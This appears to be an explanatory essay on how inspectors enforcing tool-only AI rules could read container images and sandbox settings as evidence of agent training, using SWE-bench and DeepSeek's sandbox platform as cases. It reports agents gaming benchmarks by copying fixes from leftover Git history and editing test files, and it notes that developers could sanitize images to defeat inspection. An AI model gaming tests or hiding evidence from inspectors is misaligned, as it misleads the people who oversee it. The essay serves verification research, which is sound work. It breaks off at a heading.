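# Container images and sandbox configurations as evidence of agent training

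## What an inspector would be looking at, and for

A container image is a packaged file system with start-up settings, from which a computer can launch many identical isolated environments. Software companies have long used images to ship and test programs. AI developers now also use them to train agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task through a long series of their own actions, such as running commands and editing files. The developer launches an environment from an image, lets a model work inside it, scores the result and adjusts the model. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 3.1 million such environments for 122 training runs at Amazon in two weeks. Every launch needs an image and a set of settings, so this kind of training leaves many files behind.

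Some proposals for limiting AI would restrict systems that act on their own but leave useful tools alone. To enforce such a rule, an inspector would have to tell which kind a developer is training, and container images and sandbox configurations are among the first things the inspector could ask to see.

### Two proposals that favour tools

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist at the non-profit Future of Life Institute, calls on governments to block AI systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He wants developers to build "Tool AI" instead, which people could control and use as an instrument. Under his proposal, developers would register the training of a model strong in two of the three properties with a national authority. For a model strong in all three, they would need approval of a safety plan before training began. Outright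 prohibition would apply only above a cap on computation.

An inspector would have to apply Aguirre's definitions. Aguirre considers a system's autonomy strong if the system "is able to perform, or can easily be made to perform ..." without significant human oversight. A "passive" system, which would escape the strictest liability, is "very limited in its ability even under modest modification to take actions" or to carry out complex multistep work without direct human involvement.

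*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps by a computer). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from on-site inspectors and could use only techniques from an approved list. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, "that does not advance general cognitive capabilities is permitted and encouraged".

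Neither text bans agents as such. Aguirre would allow a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, and would accept a weak general assistant under lighter requirements. Agent training would break the treaty's rules only if it were too large or used a method that the treaty's technical body had left off its list of permitted methods. A rule of "tools yes, autonomous general agents no" is therefore simpler than either proposal and in some respects stricter. It is useful because it presents the problem of evidence in its simplest form.

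Both proposals would run into that problem anyway. The treaty obliges developers to report "all training code, all training data" before a monitored run. It does not mention container images, but when an agent learns by acting, the environment generates much of the data, and an inspector would have good grounds to ask for it. (Most published verification schemes start from the chips instead: MIRI's *Summary* of such schemes includes activity logs and re-running a sample of the work.)

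Aguirre's phrase "can easily be made to perform" also limits what training files can establish. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable model that nobody can easily make autonomous. A company could train a model on text alone, and a customer could then connect it to tools. So files may show that a developer trains agents, but a lack of such files would not mean the model is only a tool.

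### How a developer trains an agent

A language model's basic training needs no environment. The model predicts the next piece of a stored text, which already contains the right answer and which the model's output doesn't change. The older forms of reinforcement learning, which is training by score, needed little more. *Agent-R1* (2025) recounts that researchers developed them largely around single responses or short chains of reasoning. For example, a model might answer a mathematics question, and a program would compare its answer with the known one.

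Agentic reinforcement learning is training in which a model takes many actions in an environment and the developer updates it according to a score for the outcome. One attempt at one task, from first action to score, is a rollout. For the software tasks that Yan and colleagues describe, the loop runs like this:

1. The trainer, the program in charge of the run, picks a task. It consists of a bug report, a project's source code at a fixed version, an image with the necessary software installed, and tests.
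2. The trainer requests a sandbox from that image. A sandbox is a running isolated environment in which the model's commands execute.
3. The model acts. An agent harness, the program that passes the model's outputs to tools and returns the results, runs a command and sends back what the command printed. The model reads it and chooses again, often over many turns. The record of all this is the transcript.
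4. When the model stops, the trainer extracts its changes to the code and applies them in a second sandbox launched from the same image. There the grader, the code that scores a rollout, runs the tests.
5. A learning algorithm compares the scores of several attempts at the same task and changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the better attempts more likely.

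Third, stored text is not enough, because what a command prints at turn twelve depends on what the model did in the previous eleven turns, and nobody can write out every possible history in advance. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek's account of its own sandbox platform, that reliable agents have to learn in real environments, not solely from static pairs of inputs and outputs.

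This loop is also close to what a tool-only rule would be meant to catch. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared models before and after such training and found that they mainly got better at recovering from errors and keeping going over long tasks, which is very nearly Aguirre's many-step ability. Their individual actions did not become uniformly better, and the advantage was substantial only when the models were allowed many turns.

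An inspector who sees only sandboxes, however, sees only the first four steps, because the fifth happens on other machines. In the system that *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes, finished rollouts and their scores leave the sandbox for a data buffer, and the trainer later sends new weights to the servers that run the model. Without the fifth step, the same procedure is an evaluation, a test of what a model can already do. Huang and colleagues note that their evaluations follow a similar path to training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), one sandbox service supported reinforcement learning, evaluations and synthetic data generation through a shared interface.

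### Images, containers and settings

A model's task might be to fix a bug in Sphinx, a program that turns text files into documentation. The task's image is a stack of layers, each a set of file changes. The bottom layer might hold the Ubuntu operating system, the next one Python, and another the Sphinx source code with the bug still in it. Together, the layers form the full file system. A container is an isolated group of processes that runs on such a file system. Each container has its own thin writable layer on top, which holds the model's edits, so a hundred containers can start from one image without changing it or interfering with each other. When the platform deletes a container, the edits are lost unless someone has saved them.

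An image has a name tag, such as "sphinx-task:latest", and a digest. Anyone with the right permissions can move the tag to a different image. The digest is a cryptographic fingerprint of one image, and changing a single byte of the image changes the digest. Yan and colleagues used digests in all their training runs, because tags would not have guaranteed that the model's attempt and the grading ran on identical images. An inspector likewise needs a digest in the log, rather than just a tag, to tie an image to the run under inspection.

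Containers on one machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, disks and devices. A program that crashes the kernel also crashes the other containers. Developers have two common ways to isolate containers more strongly. gVisor is software that handles a container's system calls (requests such as "open this file") itself, so the container rarely touches the host's kernel. A microVM, such as those run by the program Firecracker, is a small, fast-starting virtual machine with its own kernel, so a crash inside it doesn't affect anything outside it.

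At scale nobody starts containers by hand. Kubernetes, a widely used cluster manager, spreads them over many machines. A manifest is the text file that tells Kubernetes what to run and with which settings, and the smallest unit it runs is a pod: one or more containers that share a network address. Here is a short manifest, invented for illustration:

```
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: task-0417
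  labels:
    egress: denied
spec:
  runtimeClassName: gvisor
  activeDeadlineSeconds: 3600
  containers:
  - name: sandbox
    image: registry.example/sphinx-task@sha256:4be1...
    volumeMounts:
    - name: tools
      mountPath: /opt/tools
      readOnly: true
  volumes:
  - name: tools
    hostPath:
      path: /srv/tools
```

It specifies one container from one exact image (the string after "sha256" is a shortened digest), run under gVisor for at most an hour. It also mounts a directory of tools from the host machine, so the directory appears inside the container but isn't part of the image. The label "egress: denied" refers to outgoing traffic, and an egress rule sets which outside addresses a sandbox may contact. In a sample request that Huang and colleagues print, the rules let the sandbox reach the main public library of Python packages and block the one for JavaScript.

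The sandbox configuration is the full set of these settings (image, mounts, network rules, isolation software, resources, lifetime). It may be a Kubernetes file or, as in DeepSeek's sample request, a few lines of Python.

### Which file would show what

An inspector would look in different places for four features of a sandbox: mounted tools, internet access, files that persist from one action to the next, and execution in many steps.

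| Feature | Where to look | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Mounted tools | Mounts in the manifest or other sandbox configuration; the image, if the tools are part of it | Whether a model or a human programmer uses them |
| Internet access | Egress rules, in the configuration or in a separate network policy | Whether anything enforces the rules |
| Persistent files | Storage mounts and lifetime settings | Whether successive commands go to the same sandbox |
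| Multi-step execution | Environment code in the image; turn limits in the harness's settings | Whether the steps serve training or evaluation |

An inspector who examines only the image can miss the agent's tools. Amazon's service mounts a small command-running program into otherwise unmodified task images. The image itself would contain a software project and its tests, with nothing to suggest an agent, but the manifest would show the mount.

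Whether a sandbox has internet access is weak evidence for or against agent training. Yan and colleagues' software-engineering sandboxes are meant for training agents, yet they block outgoing traffic by default. An inspector can learn more from the egress rules about what an agent could have reached than about whether there was an agent.

Persistence is a better sign, though an indirect one. DeepSeek's platform offers containers that keep edited files and running services from one call to the next, as well as one-shot jobs that run a piece of code and then clean up. One-shot jobs are enough to check a program that a model wrote in a single answer, which a developer of a pure coding tool might well want to do. An agent that spends an hour on a bug needs a persistent container. A container lifetime of an hour is therefore some evidence of multi-step work, but a human developer's test environment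 can have the same setting.

If the developer has packed the environment's own code into the image, that code is the most telling evidence of multi-step execution. According to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv* page, OpenEnv is an open-source framework for packaging training environments as containers, governed by a committee that includes Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta's PyTorch group. The template in Hugging Face's *Packaging & Deploying* guide defines one function that resets the environment and another, called "step", that executes one action, adds one to a step counter and returns an observation, a reward and a marker for whether the episode is over. The template's build file copies this code into the image. Few ordinary web services return a reward, so the code points to a model acting in steps. It doesn't show whether the purpose was training or evaluation, because OpenEnv's documentation covers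 both.

Other files can look ordinary. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), another training framework, schedules each agent's run as a standard Kubernetes Job, the same type of object a company might use for a nightly backup. Other frameworks run their sandboxes on commercial services such as Modal and E2B, so an inspector may have to question those companies.

A tool-only rule like Aguirre's also depends on how general a system is, which no single image can show. A thousand images built around one warehouse robot suggest a narrow system, while a thousand images of unrelated software projects, browsers and office programs suggest a more general one. An inspector would therefore want the whole register of images, not a sample chosen by the developer.

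### Before and after something runs

Everything in the table is static evidence, which an inspector can read in files before anything runs. Run-time evidence consists of logs, network traffic and transcripts, which record what happened. The two can differ without anyone intending to deceive. In one check at Amazon, Yan and colleagues found that all six pods labelled as having no outgoing access could reach the internet. The label had no effect by itself, because only a patched version of the component that creates pods installed the block. The component now rejects the label unless it also installs the blocking rules. The label in the invented manifest above could also have no effect.

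Run-time evidence would answer some questions that the files leave open. A transcript of forty commands shows multi-step execution directly, and a record of scores being used to update weights shows training. Some developers will have such records for their own reasons. *Agent Lightning v1.0*, for example, describes a monitor that stores rollouts and pod logs to help find faults, including agents that game their scores. But an inspector cannot count on finding logs that nobody was obliged to keep, whereas a platform needs images and settings to work.

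### How far a file should shift an opinion

Since most of these files fit more than one purpose, "consistent with agent training" is too weak a test. Nearly everything in a modern data centre is consistent with it. A likelihood ratio does better. It is the probability of finding a given file if the developer is training agents, divided by the probability of finding it if the developer is not:

likelihood ratio = P(file | agents in training) ÷ P(file | no agents in training)

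A ratio of 1 means that the file is worthless as evidence, and a ratio below 1 counts against agent training. The ratio then combines with whatever the inspector believed beforehand:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no", so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an inspector starts with a 20% probability that a company trains agents, then finds an image containing a step function and a reward. If 60% of companies that train agents have such an image and 5% of other companies do, the likelihood ratio is 12. The odds rise from 1:4 to 3:1, and the probability rises to 75%. If the inspector instead finds only a manifest that selects gVisor, and 50% of companies that train agents use gVisor compared with 40% of others, the likelihood ratio is 1.25 and the probability rises to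 about 24%.

Most of the difficulty is in estimating the denominator, which depends on which companies are being inspected. The 5% might be right if one in ten companies that do not train agents evaluates them, and half of those keep such an image. For leading AI developers, it would be safer to assume that all of them evaluate agents. If half still keep such an image, the denominator is 50%, the ratio falls to 1.2, and finding the image raises the inspector's estimate that the company trains agents to only 23%.

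Failing to find the image is weaker evidence than finding it. With the original numbers, the ratio for its absence is 40% divided by 95%, or about 0.42, which lowers the probability from 20% to roughly 10%. This assumes that developers leave their images as they are. They may instead sanitize an image or configuration, which means removing what would reveal its purpose, even if they only want smaller files. If sanitizing left a recognisable image at 5% of the companies that train agents, the ratio would be 1 whether or not the inspector found one, and the probability would stay at 20%.

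An inspector who finds several such signals can multiply their ratios only if the signals are independent, meaning that once it is settled whether the company trains agents, finding one makes the other no more likely. Signals from one software stack usually aren't independent. A single OpenEnv command creates the settings file, the build file and the skeleton of the environment code, and an Amazon pod gets its mounted program and its resource limits from the same service. The inspector should therefore multiply by the ratio for the second signal given that the first is already there. If the settings file always comes with the step function, that ratio is 1. An inspector who instead gave each a ratio of 12 would get a combined ratio of 144, and so odds of 36 to 1 and a probability of 97%, when the evidence supports 75%. Records from a separate system, such as a trainer's log of new weights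 sent to the model servers, would add much more than another file from the same template.

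## Reading a software-engineering task image

The best-known public task images belong to SWE-bench, a benchmark built from 2,294 real issues (bug reports and requests for changes) in 12 Python projects. For each issue, a model gets the issue's text and the project's code as it stood just before a human programmer's solution went in. The model succeeds if the tests that came with the human solution pass. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people have checked.

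Programmers keep such projects in Git, which stores each saved version, called a commit, under a long identifier. They commonly build images with a program called Docker, from a list of instructions called a Dockerfile. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, has published ready-made images for 2,290 of the tasks. It also printed the build files for one of them, which comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Condensed, with sizes from before Epoch AI slimmed the images, an inspector would find roughly this:

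```
SETTINGS
name             swe-bench.eval.x86_64.django__django-13371
user             not set (so root, the administrator)
working folder   /testbed
environment      PATH=/opt/miniconda3/bin:...
start command    /bin/bash

BUILD HISTORY, oldest step first
FROM ubuntu:22.04
RUN  apt install ...
RUN  install Miniconda (manages Python versions)
RUN  adduser --gecos 'dog' nonroot
COPY setup_env.sh to /root, then run it
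COPY setup_repo.sh to /root, then run it         330 MB

FILES
/testbed              Django at commit 3a9f192b...
/testbed/tests        Django's tests as of that commit
/testbed/.git         Django's version history   291 MB
/root/setup_env.sh    installs Python 3.6 and dependencies
/root/setup_repo.sh   copies Django from GitHub, goes back
                      to 3a9f192b..., removes link to GitHub
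```

Ubuntu and the search path for programs are not useful evidence, because so many images have them. The start command, inherited from Ubuntu, only opens a command line. An image for a live website would normally start the website, so this one is probably meant for a person or program that will run commands. This inference is weak, because a harness can replace the start command at launch.

Python's maintainers stopped supporting version 3.6 in December 2021, four months before Ubuntu 22.04 came out, so the builder put an obsolete Python on a newer operating system. That suggests someone was reconstructing an old state of a project, although a company that maintains old software might do the same.

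The most useful file is `setup_repo.sh`. The build history shows only that the builder ran a script, but the script is still in the image, so the inspector can read its commands. With the commit's identifier, the inspector can look in Django's public history for the fix that came next. The builder also removed the link to GitHub, which a programmer would normally keep to fetch other people's changes and send back new ones. Removing it makes sense if whoever works in the copy is not supposed to see later versions.

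The "nonroot" account is useful because some projects' tests have to run without administrator rights. Its description, "dog", has no practical use, and few other people would have typed it, so it links the image to SWE-bench's build files even if someone has renamed the image. LogicStar's *How We Made SWE-Bench 50x Smaller* (2025) mentions a similar leftover, a 136 MB Miniconda installer in every image. Anyone who wanted smaller images would delete the installer early on, without meaning to hide anything from inspectors.

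### Next to an ordinary testing image

Software teams often use containers for continuous integration, the practice of running tests automatically whenever someone changes the code. Their images look much like the one above, partly because task images reuse some of a project's own test setup. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, used the projects' testing scripts to help work out which dependencies their task images needed.

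The clearest difference between a task image and a team's testing image is usually in how they handle the code. A task image contains the code, fixed at one old commit, whereas a testing image tends to contain the tools and dependencies, and the testing system fetches the newest code for each run. Finding an old commit in an image is moderate evidence at best that it is a task image, because teams also keep old versions, for instance to support customers who never upgraded.

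An inspector usually can't tell from an image that tests were withheld. According to Epoch AI, each SWE-bench task comes with the human solution, the new tests that accompanied it, and a list of the tests that should pass afterwards. The model gets none of these. They are stored in a separate dataset, and any copy of Django at the same commit would also lack the new tests. Removing tests that already existed at that commit would be stronger evidence, because the inspector could spot the gap by comparing the folder with the public project, and a testing image without tests has no obvious ordinary use. Some trainers have a reason to remove them. *LEGO-RL* withholds tests until grading because agents had edited the test files in between 2.4% and 19.4% of cases.

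The list of installed programs is of limited help in telling whether an image was built for an agent. Codegen's *Base Image* documents the image behind a commercial coding agent. It has recent versions of Python and Node.js, search tools, two text editors and a web server, which would also suit a human developer.

Sibling images are the strongest evidence. In the full SWE-bench, 850 images contain Django, each prepared for a different issue, and they share only 12 sets of dependencies. A company whose product depends on Django might test the product against five or ten versions of it, but would have no everyday reason to keep hundreds of Django snapshots, each taken just before a known fix. Researchers who study automatic bug repair do collect such snapshots, so the inspector would have to consider what kind of organisation owns them. If the owner is an AI developer, hundreds of sibling images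 make it very likely that some automated system works through the tasks, but they don't show whether the developer is training that system or testing it.

### The public collections

The size and make-up of a collection can help answer that last question. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) lists ten collections in Tencent's infrastructure for agentic reinforcement learning, with 74,379 tasks in total. The list includes both benchmarks and training sets. Three of the four counts below match the published sizes.

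| Collection | Published tasks | Tencent's count | Projects | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 2,294 | 12 | one per task |
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 2,438 | 11 | one per task |
| SWE-rebench | 21,336 | 21,336 | 3,468 | one per task |
| SWE-smith | 50,137 | 38,513 | 128 | one per project |

Tan and colleagues do not explain why they have 11,624 fewer SWE-smith tasks than the dataset's paper. The public Python set has not shrunk. SWE-bench's *SWE-smith* page now lists about 50,900 tasks, with separate sets for Go, Java and other languages. Tencent may have used a subset, as Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) did in *SWE-MiniSandbox*, where they kept only the roughly 20,000 tasks that worked with the default installation commands.

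The SWE-rebench figure matches, but it may overstate how many ready-made images users have had. *SWE-World* (2026) counts only about 6,500 SWE-rebench tasks in a comparison of datasets that come with Docker environments.

Pan and colleagues built SWE-Gym largely by hand, which took about 200 person-hours. They set up the dependencies for each task and checked that the human solution passed more tests than the original code. The resulting images take up 6 TB.

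*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) automated the same job. It started with about 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and filtered them to about 153,400 candidates. A language model then read each project's files and wrote installation instructions, which it could revise if they failed. The pipeline kept a task only if at least one of the new tests failed before the human fix and all the tests that had failed passed after it. In 31% of the projects, the model found working instructions for at least one task.

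In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) reversed the order by getting the latest commit of a project running and then breaking it in hundreds of ways. They asked language models to rewrite functions badly, used a program to alter the code, and undid old fixes. They kept a change if it made at least one passing test fail. The collection took $1,360 and about 20 hours of one researcher's time to build, so an inspector can't infer from tens of thousands of tasks that a large company made them.

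SWE-smith also lacks two of the signs above, an old commit and thousands of related images. Its images hold a recent, working version of each project, because the bug is a separate file that the harness applies when a task starts. An inspector would find only 128 images, which look much like a software team's own. Disk space is also a poor guide to the number of tasks, since by Yuan and colleagues' figures SWE-Gym needs 2.5 GB per task and SWE-smith 5.9 MB. To count the tasks, the inspector would need the dataset that goes with the images.

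A very large collection of tasks suggests training more than evaluation. Badertdinov and colleagues use just 294 tasks for their public ranking of models, and they built the other 21,000 or so with reinforcement learning in mind. Running a model on all of them just to measure it would be expensive and not very informative. But large collections can have other uses, as when Tencent's engineers launched all 74,379 tasks to test their isolation software.

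The choice of projects also hints at whether a company is training or evaluating a model. SWE-Gym and SWE-smith left out the 12 projects in SWE-bench so that a model trained on their tasks would not have practised on the benchmark's projects. A company with images from those 12 projects is therefore probably evaluating, and one with thousands of images from other projects is more likely to be training. This inference can fail, because Amazon used SWE-bench Verified images in training runs.

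An image's name can identify its task, but it is a less reliable guide to how the image is used. Image names in *SWE rebench V2*, a newer collection in more programming languages, include the project, a pull-request number and the start of the commit's identifier, which are enough to find the task. The name of a SWE-rebench image in *mirror SWE rebench*, a user's copy of the dataset, begins with "sweb.eval", even though the dataset's builders meant it for training. The "eval" evidently comes from SWE-bench's naming scheme, so it isn't evidence of how anyone uses the image.

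A company can also rename its images in minutes. Renaming doesn't change an image's digest, so an inspector could still compare it with the digests in the public collections. A match would be close to conclusive evidence of where the image came from, but a mismatch would mean little, because Epoch AI points out that two builds from the same SWE-bench Dockerfile can differ. Each build downloads whatever versions of the dependencies are current that day.

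### Fixes left in the history

Going back to an old commit does not delete the newer ones. Git can keep them in the same hidden folder, where a user may reach them through, for example, a later release's tag. Epoch AI's engineer noticed this while working on the SWE-bench images and warned that a model could look up the solution there, but thought the models of the time were unlikely to do so.

By September 2025, agents had exploited later commits in SWE-bench images to cheat, according to LogicStar. SWE-bench's maintainers described the problem as an ordinary bug, saying they had written code to hide the later history and wrongly believed it was enough. They prepared new images without those commits. They also thought the bug had affected only a tiny fraction of runs, although their search had been quick and they had no automatic way to check the existing transcripts.

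The same mistake turned up in other collections. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, found later commits in some environments from SWE-bench Multilingual, a companion benchmark, and removed them before testing. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) measured the effect in SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of 731 tasks, by running models in the public images and in cleaned copies with identical project files. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 57.45% of the tasks in the public images and 50.58% in the cleaned copies, while GPT-5.4's score fell by 3.32 percentage points.

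*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a transcript in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 searches the history of a Django task from SWE-bench Verified, finds the fix, notices that its own copy doesn't have it yet, and reproduces it, including the comments. This isn't necessarily a sign of bad intent. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) notes of a similar case that a human developer given the same job would have looked in the same place.

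Leftover commits are useful to an inspector because the newest one gives the earliest date on which the builder could have copied the project, and the later fixes help identify the task. But builders now have a good reason, unrelated to inspections, to remove them. *LEGO-RL* found agents reading the Git history in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases before it introduced a defence, and a model that scores well this way learns to look up answers.

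Builders do this cleaning at different times, which affects what an inspector can conclude from a stored image. The Dockerfiles in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* replace the history with a single commit during the build, so the image's project folder does not contain the later versions, though deleted files can survive in a lower layer. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes removing the later history only when a container starts. Cursor, which makes a code editor, swaps in a one-commit history just before the agent starts and restores the original for scoring, and *LEGO-RL* does much the same. When the cleaning happens this late, the stored image can still contain the fix, so finding it there does not establish that the agent could read it.

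A one-commit history in a mature project is only weak evidence that someone prepared the image for an agent. Ordinary testing systems often fetch only the newest commit because that is faster.

### Desktop and browser images

Agents that use a computer through its screen need a different sort of image, because the model receives screenshots and sends back clicks and keystrokes. The image usually contains a virtual display (a screen that exists only in memory), a window manager, a browser or some office programs, and a tool for moving the pointer. An ordinary server program needs almost none of these. However, teams that test websites also run browsers on virtual displays, and some companies give their staff remote desktops.

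Copied websites are harder to explain as ordinary testing, because a shop's engineers test their own shop. If an image holds imitations of a well-known shop, a forum and a mail service, with the shop full of invented customers and orders, someone evidently wants a visitor to be able to buy things and send messages without consequences. A company might train new employees on such copies, but it probably wouldn't add a script that checks whether the visitor has ordered one pair of blue socks in size 9. An image with that script contains a task and its grader as well as a place to work. The sites and programs across a set of such images also show what kinds of work the agent practises.

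This kind of evidence is harder to remove than setup scripts or a Git history, because a coding task still works without those, while a browser task needs the browser and the shop. However, the builder can put the shop in a separate container, which may leave little more than a browser and a display in the agent's image. The inspector would then need to ask for the images of everything the sandbox connects to.

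### Which model, how many steps, and what happened to the score

Nothing in the Django image identifies a model, and any model that can send commands to the image can use it. Even a record of which model worked in the image could mislead, because a different model may have been trained on the transcripts. Pan and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet work on SWE-Gym tasks, kept 491 successful transcripts, and trained versions of a third model, Qwen 2.5 Coder, to imitate them.

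The number of steps depends on the harness and the model. Yang and colleagues stopped their agents after 75 steps. Zheng and colleagues, using SWE-bench images, allowed up to 300 turns and an hour of work. During one of the *LEGO-RL* training runs, the average attempt grew from 46.6 to 83.1 turns on the same set of tasks, so the images would have been identical at both averages.

The image also doesn't show whether a score changed any weights. Amazon trained on SWE-bench Verified images, while Epoch AI uses images of the same tasks only for evaluation. Launch records might help a little. Yuan and colleagues trained on 16 tasks at a time with eight attempts at each, so a log of their run would show groups of eight sandboxes for the same task. But evaluators repeat tasks too. Zheng and colleagues ran each configuration three times to get a stable average. An inspector who found eight launches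 of one image would have a reason to ask for the trainer's records, and would need them to find out whether the scores led to an update.

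## DeepSeek's platform: environments assembled at start-up

The images in the public collections are more or less complete, but DeepSeek assembles most of its environments from separate parts when a sandbox starts, so no single file matches the environment the model works in. DeepSeek's platform, DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec), has run all the sandboxes for reinforcement learning and evaluation from DeepSeek V3.2 to V4.1, according to Huang and colleagues.

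### The creation request

A trainer or other program asks DSec for a sandbox in a few lines of Python. Huang and colleagues print a minimal example. Its fields bear on the four features (mounted tools, internet access, persistent files and multi-step execution) as follows:

| Field | Value in the example | Feature it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Image name | `sphinx-9658:official` | None directly, but it points to a task |
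| Memory and processors | 4,096 MB, 4 cores | None |
| Idle timeout | 300 seconds | Persistent files and, weakly, multi-step execution |
| Network rules | Python packages allowed, JavaScript packages denied | Internet access |
| First user | root | None directly |

Sphinx is one of the projects in SWE-bench, which names its tasks by project and number, so the image probably holds a SWE-bench task. The request gives a tag, "official", but no digest, so it doesn't specify exactly which files the sandbox contains.

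DSec's idle timeout stops a sandbox after five minutes without activity, though most sandboxes last more than fifteen minutes in total. Someone who chooses this setting expects pauses between commands, such as the time a model takes to write the next one. A programmer at a keyboard would also need the sandbox to wait, but a test job that runs straight through would not.

The network rules refer to package sources by name. These sources can be outside websites or mirrors, which are copies of package libraries on other servers, so "Python packages allowed" doesn't by itself show that traffic reaches the public internet. Package sources can also give an agent a route to outside material, as a later section describes. DSec enforces the rules by attaching a small filter program to each sandbox, which checks the address, port and protocol of every connection and rejects any that aren't on the allowed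 list. The trainer can change the list while the sandbox is running, because different stages of a task need different connections. An inspector who has only the creation request therefore knows the initial rules but can't tell whether they changed later.

Containers usually run as root by default, so root access is little evidence of an agent. It is also a less reliable guide to an agent's powers than it seems, because DSec's access controls stop even root processes in a sandbox from reading certain files or using certain internal connections.

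The sandbox request doesn't identify a model or a purpose, and training frameworks, evaluation frameworks and data-preparation programs all use the same interface. The trainer's code generates each request when it needs one, and the request is lost unless somebody logs it, whereas a Kubernetes manifest usually exists as a file. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on a later model, explains that DSec uses its own scheduler instead of Kubernetes, so an inspector who asked for the sandboxes' manifests might get nothing.

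### Three sources for one file system

Huang and colleagues divide the contents of a sandbox into three parts. The base image holds the operating system and general software, such as Ubuntu with Python 3.10. The workspace holds a task's source code and the packages it depends on. Toolkits hold programs that DeepSeek updates often, including its own agent harness, the DeepSeek Harness.

When DSec creates a container, it stacks the read-only base image, workspace and toolkits in that order, then adds the usual writable layer on top. If two layers contain the same folder, the contents merge. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a file in an upper layer hides any file with the same name and location in a lower one. So a toolkit can replace a program in the base image, and the version an inspector finds there may not be the one the model runs.

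An ordinary image is a stack of layers chosen when the image is built, so one digest covers the whole stack. DeepSeek added about 30 lines to Docker's code to insert layers when a container starts. An inspector would therefore need a list of the base image, the workspace and every toolkit in each sandbox, with the exact version of each.

DeepSeek does this to simplify maintenance. In one week its containers used more than 100,000 workspaces. If each workspace's image included the harness, DeepSeek would have to rebuild all those images for every new version of the harness. Because the harness is in a separate layer, DeepSeek only has to rebuild that layer. The engineers also tried sending the workspace and tools as a compressed archive and unpacking it in every sandbox. The same evaluation workload took 79 minutes that way and 45 minutes with layers. A developer therefore has good reasons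 to keep agent tools out of its images even if it isn't trying to hide anything.

A base image may therefore contain no agent tools. Finding Ubuntu with Python 3.10, for example, has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence of agent training. Huang and colleagues found that 67.8% of sandboxes needed at least one workspace or toolkit in addition to the base image. The microVMs are the extreme case. They all used one of two base images, so an inspector who obtained both would learn almost nothing about the 53,590 workspaces.

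Layering also makes it harder to match DeepSeek's images with public ones. DSec converts container images from the standard format into a compressed read-only one, and it merges neighbouring layers that are small enough, to have fewer to mount. Both steps change an image's bytes, and therefore its digest, even if every file inside stays the same. The inspector would have to compare the files or ask for the original images. The image in the sample request comes from a registry, a server that stores images, so DeepSeek presumably keeps at least some of the originals.

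### Where the harness runs

*LEGO-RL* describes a simpler way to keep the harness out of the image. The framework takes a finished task image and mounts a fixed version of the agent program as a read-only folder. In a test on 50 tasks, the median time to set up the agent was 0.51 seconds with the mount and 7.82 seconds when each sandbox installed the program itself. Each training batch had 64 tasks with eight attempts at each, so mounting would save roughly an hour of sandbox time per batch.

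A mount is easier for an inspector to spot than one of DeepSeek's toolkits, because it has its own folder and its own entry in the sandbox configuration. DeepSeek's engineers considered mounts but rejected them because a mount hides whatever was already in its folder, and some tools fail if they can't write to their own installation folder.

Since the harness is separate, a developer can use the same images with several harnesses. *LEGO-RL* trained a model on one list of 2,699 tasks with OpenHands SDK, Claude Code and OpenCode, in three separate runs. Even before training, the same model solved 64.0% of SWE-bench Verified with OpenHands SDK and 57.2% with OpenCode. An inspector with only the task images could not tell which harness the developer used, and so could not say exactly what system the developer was building. *Polar* (2026), another training framework, has ready-made adapters for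 six harnesses. Each is a small piece of code that writes the harness's settings and supplies the shell commands that start it.

The task's settings file can reveal much more than its image. The excerpt in *LEGO-RL* gives the image name, one processor and 4,096 MB of memory, all of which would suit an ordinary test. It also has sections headed "agent" and "verifier", each with a limit of 3,000 seconds, and an ordinary test would not need a 50-minute limit for an agent. The file still doesn't show whether the task was for training or evaluation, because its format comes from Harbor, a framework for both.

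Some harnesses run outside the sandbox. According to *DeltaBox* (2026), which presents a system for saving and restoring sandboxes, OpenHands and the research agent SWE-agent run their control logic on the host machine. Even the complete stack of layers would then contain no harness. At most, the inspector might find a small resident program that accepts commands from outside, but a remote desktop for human programmers could include a similar program.

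Before V4.1, DeepSeek ran the loop that passed commands between model and sandbox on the GPU servers, next to the trainer. Since V4.1, the harness and its tools have run in the sandbox, and a second container, called the worker, manages the rollout. Huang and colleagues explain that under the old arrangement, a higher-priority job could take the GPUs at any time and kill the loop, while the sandbox survived with half-finished work in it. So an inspector who saw a harness appear in DeepSeek's sandboxes would be wrong to conclude that the company had just begun to train agents.

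The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the opposite approach to packaging, in which each task image is self-contained and holds the operating system, programming tools, dependencies and source code. An inspector who opened one would see the whole task. But the report doesn't list the harness among the contents, so the inspector could still miss the agent.

### One week's inventory

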